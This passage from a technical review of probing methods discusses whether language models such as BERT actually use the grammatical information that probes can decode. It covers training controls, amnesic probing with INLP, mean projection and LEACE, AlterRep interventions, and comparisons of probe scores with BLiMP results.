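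Emneby and colleagues tested such probes on Llama 2 7B, using 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They took the part of one person's vector that lies along the probe's direction, put it into another person's vector, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. The probe without a penalty fitted the birth years best, with a mean squared error of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the penalized probe that worked best in the swaps. But swapping along the unpenalized probe's direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap, while swapping along the penalized probe's direction reduced it to 7.1.

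The 0.07 partly reflects overfitting, because the researchers measured it on the training examples. They found a similar result in a small transformer using every possible input up to a fixed length, so overfitting to a sample can't explain that result. Edge probes predict labels with an MLP, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. But they too are trained only to predict the correct labels, which doesn't require them to use the same information as the encoder.

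What a probe uses may only partly overlap with what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a probe on Gemma 2 9B that separates true statements from false ones. The study splits the model's vectors into many learned features and removes some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

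### Training on a task that doesn't need the property

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on subsets of MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Within each subset, one grammatical property never varied. For tense, they selected the 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help an encoder choose between the answers. They made similar subsets with only singular subjects and only singular objects, and trained the same encoders on equally large samples of the ordinary data for comparison.

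They then trained an MLP on the sentence vectors to predict each property, using different target words in training and testing so that it couldn't memorize them. The table gives the MLP's accuracy for a recurrent encoder that averages its token vectors. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Property varied in the encoder's training (%) | Property constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
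| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across all four encoder designs, the two scores never differed by more than 2.7 points. Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors that the encoders started with. When the researchers replaced these with random vectors and trained on all of MNLI, the accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance. With random starting vectors, accuracy was again similar whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

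An artificial task gave a similar result. The "sentences" were strings of letters, and the right answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The inserted letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe identified the strings containing it with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller encoders, so spare capacity may be one reason that networks keep information the task doesn't require.

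These experiments are good evidence that a network can encode a property its training never rewarded, but much weaker evidence that BERT doesn't use the grammatical information it encodes. The encoders were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, and the researchers deliberately made the property useless. BERT learned to fill in missing words, and number and tense often help with that, for example in choosing between "walk" and "walks". Finding out whether BERT uses number and tense requires changing BERT's own vectors.

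### Removing a property from BERT's vectors

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT-base and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. If BERT uses a property to predict words, deleting that property should lower its accuracy.

Their deletion method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear classifier to predict the property. The classifier's weights, w, define a direction, and its score for a vector h depends only on the part of h that lies along it. INLP subtracts that part:

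h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then w · h is 4 and w · w is 2. The new vector h′ is (3, 1) − (4/2) × (1, 1) = (1, −1), and its score, w · h′, is 0. The same calculation gives every other vector a score of 0, so the classifier can't tell them apart. A different classifier may still find the property along another direction, so INLP trains a new one on the changed vectors and repeats the subtraction. It stops when the new classifier is at most one percentage point better than always choosing the most common label.

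Each round removes one direction per label. Removing the 41 dependency labels took 18 rounds, which deleted 738 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers. Some of these directions overlap, but deleting so many would harm word prediction whatever they contained. Elazar and colleagues therefore also measured the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. Only damage beyond what the random deletion caused counts as evidence that BERT used the property.

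The table gives their results when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Before any deletion, its accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
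| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about the 12 parts of speech clearly reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Accuracy fell by 32 points, compared with fewer than five when random directions were removed. The result for dependency labels is hard to interpret, because even removing random directions eliminated almost all of BERT's accuracy. A probe could identify where phrases begin and end, but removing that information slightly improved word prediction, so Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries at this point in the network.

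Phrase boundaries are the paper's best example of information that can be decoded but isn't used, with two qualifications. First, when the word to be predicted was hidden, as in BERT's pretraining, accuracy started at 57.7%. Deleting phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and deleting phrase ends by 1.5, while random deletion lowered it by less than half a point. Second, deleting phrase boundaries from the middle layers did more harm than deleting them from the others. BERT may therefore use the boundaries in the middle layers, leaving them readable in the last layer after it no longer needs them.

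The layer where a property matters can also differ from the layer where a probe first finds it. When the words were visible, a probe could identify the 12 parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but deleting the part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, where performance fell by about 41 points. Parts of speech had the lowest expected layer in the edge probing results.

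Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation (about 0.09) between a property's probing accuracy and the damage from removing it. This is weak evidence by itself, since they tested only six properties and deleted between 22 and 738 directions per property. They acknowledge that these differences prevent them from ranking the properties by importance.

Removing a property can also show which words it matters for, which a probing score can't. With the target words hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT often predicted a content word in place of a function word, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

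### Does removal delete too much or too little?

INLP's random control doesn't always produce the same result. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and compared INLP with two more targeted methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which is the difference between the average vector of tokens with that label and the average vector of all other tokens. LEACE also removes only one direction per label, and is proven to leave no linear information about the labels. For dependency labels, both methods removed 41 directions, while INLP removed 779 this time.

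The table shows word prediction accuracy after each deletion. The figures in brackets show accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any deletion was 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

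With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so those results give no evidence of use. With the other two methods, targeted deletion still did damage, while random deletion did almost none. This is better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech and dependency labels to predict words. These results also suggest a much smaller effect, since deleting dependency labels caused a drop of 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 87 in the original experiment. Most of the original damage was therefore probably to other information.

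Even a precise deletion can remove information that merely correlates with the property. English subjects tend to come early in the sentence, so deleting information about subjects may also delete some information about position. Deleting random directions can't control for this, because they have no particular connection to subjects or position.

Both studies therefore include another check, which adds the correct labels back to the vectors and retrains the final layer. After mean projection or LEACE, accuracy recovered to about 97%. This supports the view that accuracy had fallen because BERT lost the labels, but 97% is higher than the original accuracy. The added labels and retraining must have given BERT help it didn't originally have, and that help could also have compensated for other losses.

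Some evidence suggests that a deletion can be selective. When Acevedo and colleagues removed the syntactic component from sentence vectors, a probe became much worse at identifying the sequence of parts of speech, but the vectors became about 5% better at finding a sentence's paraphrase. Removing components from other sentences had little effect on either test. Both tests measure only the vectors, so they don't show whether the deletion affects what the model writes.

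A deletion may instead leave usable information behind. INLP, mean projection and LEACE target only information that a linear classifier can find, and later layers can recompute a property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems on BERT. The task was to fill in the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They changed the subject's grammatical number in the vector for the blank, then used separately trained probes to check the result. Completeness measures how fully the subject's number changed. Selectivity, which differs from Hewitt and Liang's measure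 of the same name, measures how well the intervention preserved the other noun's number. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two.

After a complete deletion, the checking probe should give singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each. If it gives 0.8 and 0.2 instead, each probability is off by 0.3, and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. At BERT's last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46.

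A method called AlterRep did much better with the same kind of classifiers. It moves the vector to the other side of the classifier's boundary instead of deleting the property, so that singular becomes plural. In the earlier example, it could turn (3, 1) into (−1, −3), which changes the score from 4 to −4. AlterRep's completeness was 1.00, its selectivity 0.72 and its reliability 0.83. Canby and colleagues suggest that replacement works better because it matches a change that occurs in language. "Boy" can become "boys", but no English noun lacks grammatical number, so a vector with its number deleted may be unlike any the checking probe was trained on.

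The intervention also changed BERT's behaviour. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep removed nearly all of that accuracy under most settings. This is strong evidence that BERT's choice of verb depends on what the intervention changed, which was mainly the subject's number. But this evidence applies only to the last layer. Nonlinear methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, and no method was reliable at every layer. The checks themselves rely on probes, so they can miss changes to information those probes don't measure.

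### Do probing scores predict behaviour?

If probing scores measured the grammar that models use, models with higher scores would handle grammar better. Agarwal and colleagues tested this prediction on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three probes to recover dependency trees: the structural probe, a variant of it, and a probe that picks out each word's head. To measure how well the models handle grammar, they used BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model succeeds on a pair such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

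The structural probe's score explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models, and the relation was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The head-word probe's score explained none of it. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, only agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to was significantly related to any of the grammatical probes. Agarwal and colleagues advise caution even about that result, because a control probe for non-grammatical word similarity significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which should be unrelated to it.

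They also looked at individual sentences in four difficult sets, such as those where another noun separates the subject from its verb. For each sentence, they checked whether the structural probe found the link most relevant to the choice. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe was right and the model wrong, or the reverse, in 40–60% of cases. If each were right half the time and their errors were unrelated, this would happen in 50% of cases.

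These results are good evidence against using probing scores to rank models by their grammar, but they don't show that the models ignore syntax. Most of the models did well on BLiMP, which left little variation to explain, and a model can choose the right verb without encoding the whole tree in a form that a linear probe can recover. Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions, and none of their probes was an edge probe.

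In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) used probes closer to edge probing. They trained a small classifier to score how parallel two stretches of text were, using the vectors that Llama 3 models produced for each. One task used Latin sermons by Augustine, in which neighbouring phrases often mirror each other's structure, and the other used short stories that illustrate the same proverb. They also prompted models to rate the candidate matches directly. The reported scores are mean average precision, which is 1 when every true match ranks above every false one.

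| Task | Probe on Llama 3 | Prompted Llama 3 | Prompted GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel phrases | 0.93 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Parallel stories | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 |

McGovern and colleagues interpret the gap on phrases as information that Llama encodes but can't use when prompted. But a baseline that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, higher than the probe. The probe's vectors came from whole sermons and could reflect distance, whereas the prompts presented the candidates in random order to remove that clue. Part of the gap may therefore come from the different inputs. The agreement on stories is also less meaningful than it looks, because when the Llama models were prompted to compare a true match with a false one, they ranked the true one higher less than half the time. A score of 0.35 was therefore no better than chance.

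A cleaner comparison takes both measurements from the same run of the model. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) does this for questions about which of two events caused the other. It compares a linear probe on the model's vectors with the model's yes-or-no answer. Again, the models could encode the direction of causation without their answers reflecting it.

### What a causal result would add to an edge probing score

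The training controls, removal experiments and behavioural comparisons all indicate that a probing score does not measure how much a model uses what the probe finds, but they don't consistently show that decodable grammar generally goes unused. Only the removal and replacement experiments test use directly, and the most precise of them suggest that BERT relies on parts of speech, dependency labels and grammatical number.

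None of these experiments changed a relation between two spans, which most edge probing tasks test. Even the dependency labels that Elazar and colleagues deleted were properties of single words. An edge probe's score shows that the vectors for "Mary" and "pushed" contain enough information to label Mary as the pusher. A causal experiment could change those two vectors until the probe labelled her as the one pushed, while keeping the other tokens' vectors the same. The nonlinear methods that Canby and colleagues tested work with an MLP, so they could in principle be adapted to an edge probe.

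If the model then answered "Mary" when asked who was pushed, and random changes of the same size had no such effect, this would be evidence that later steps depend on something in those vectors at that layer. No edge probing score can provide that evidence. The result still wouldn't explain how the model works out the answer. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can affect several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A negative result would be ambiguous too, because the vector for "John" might also contain the information that he was pushed, and the model could use that instead.
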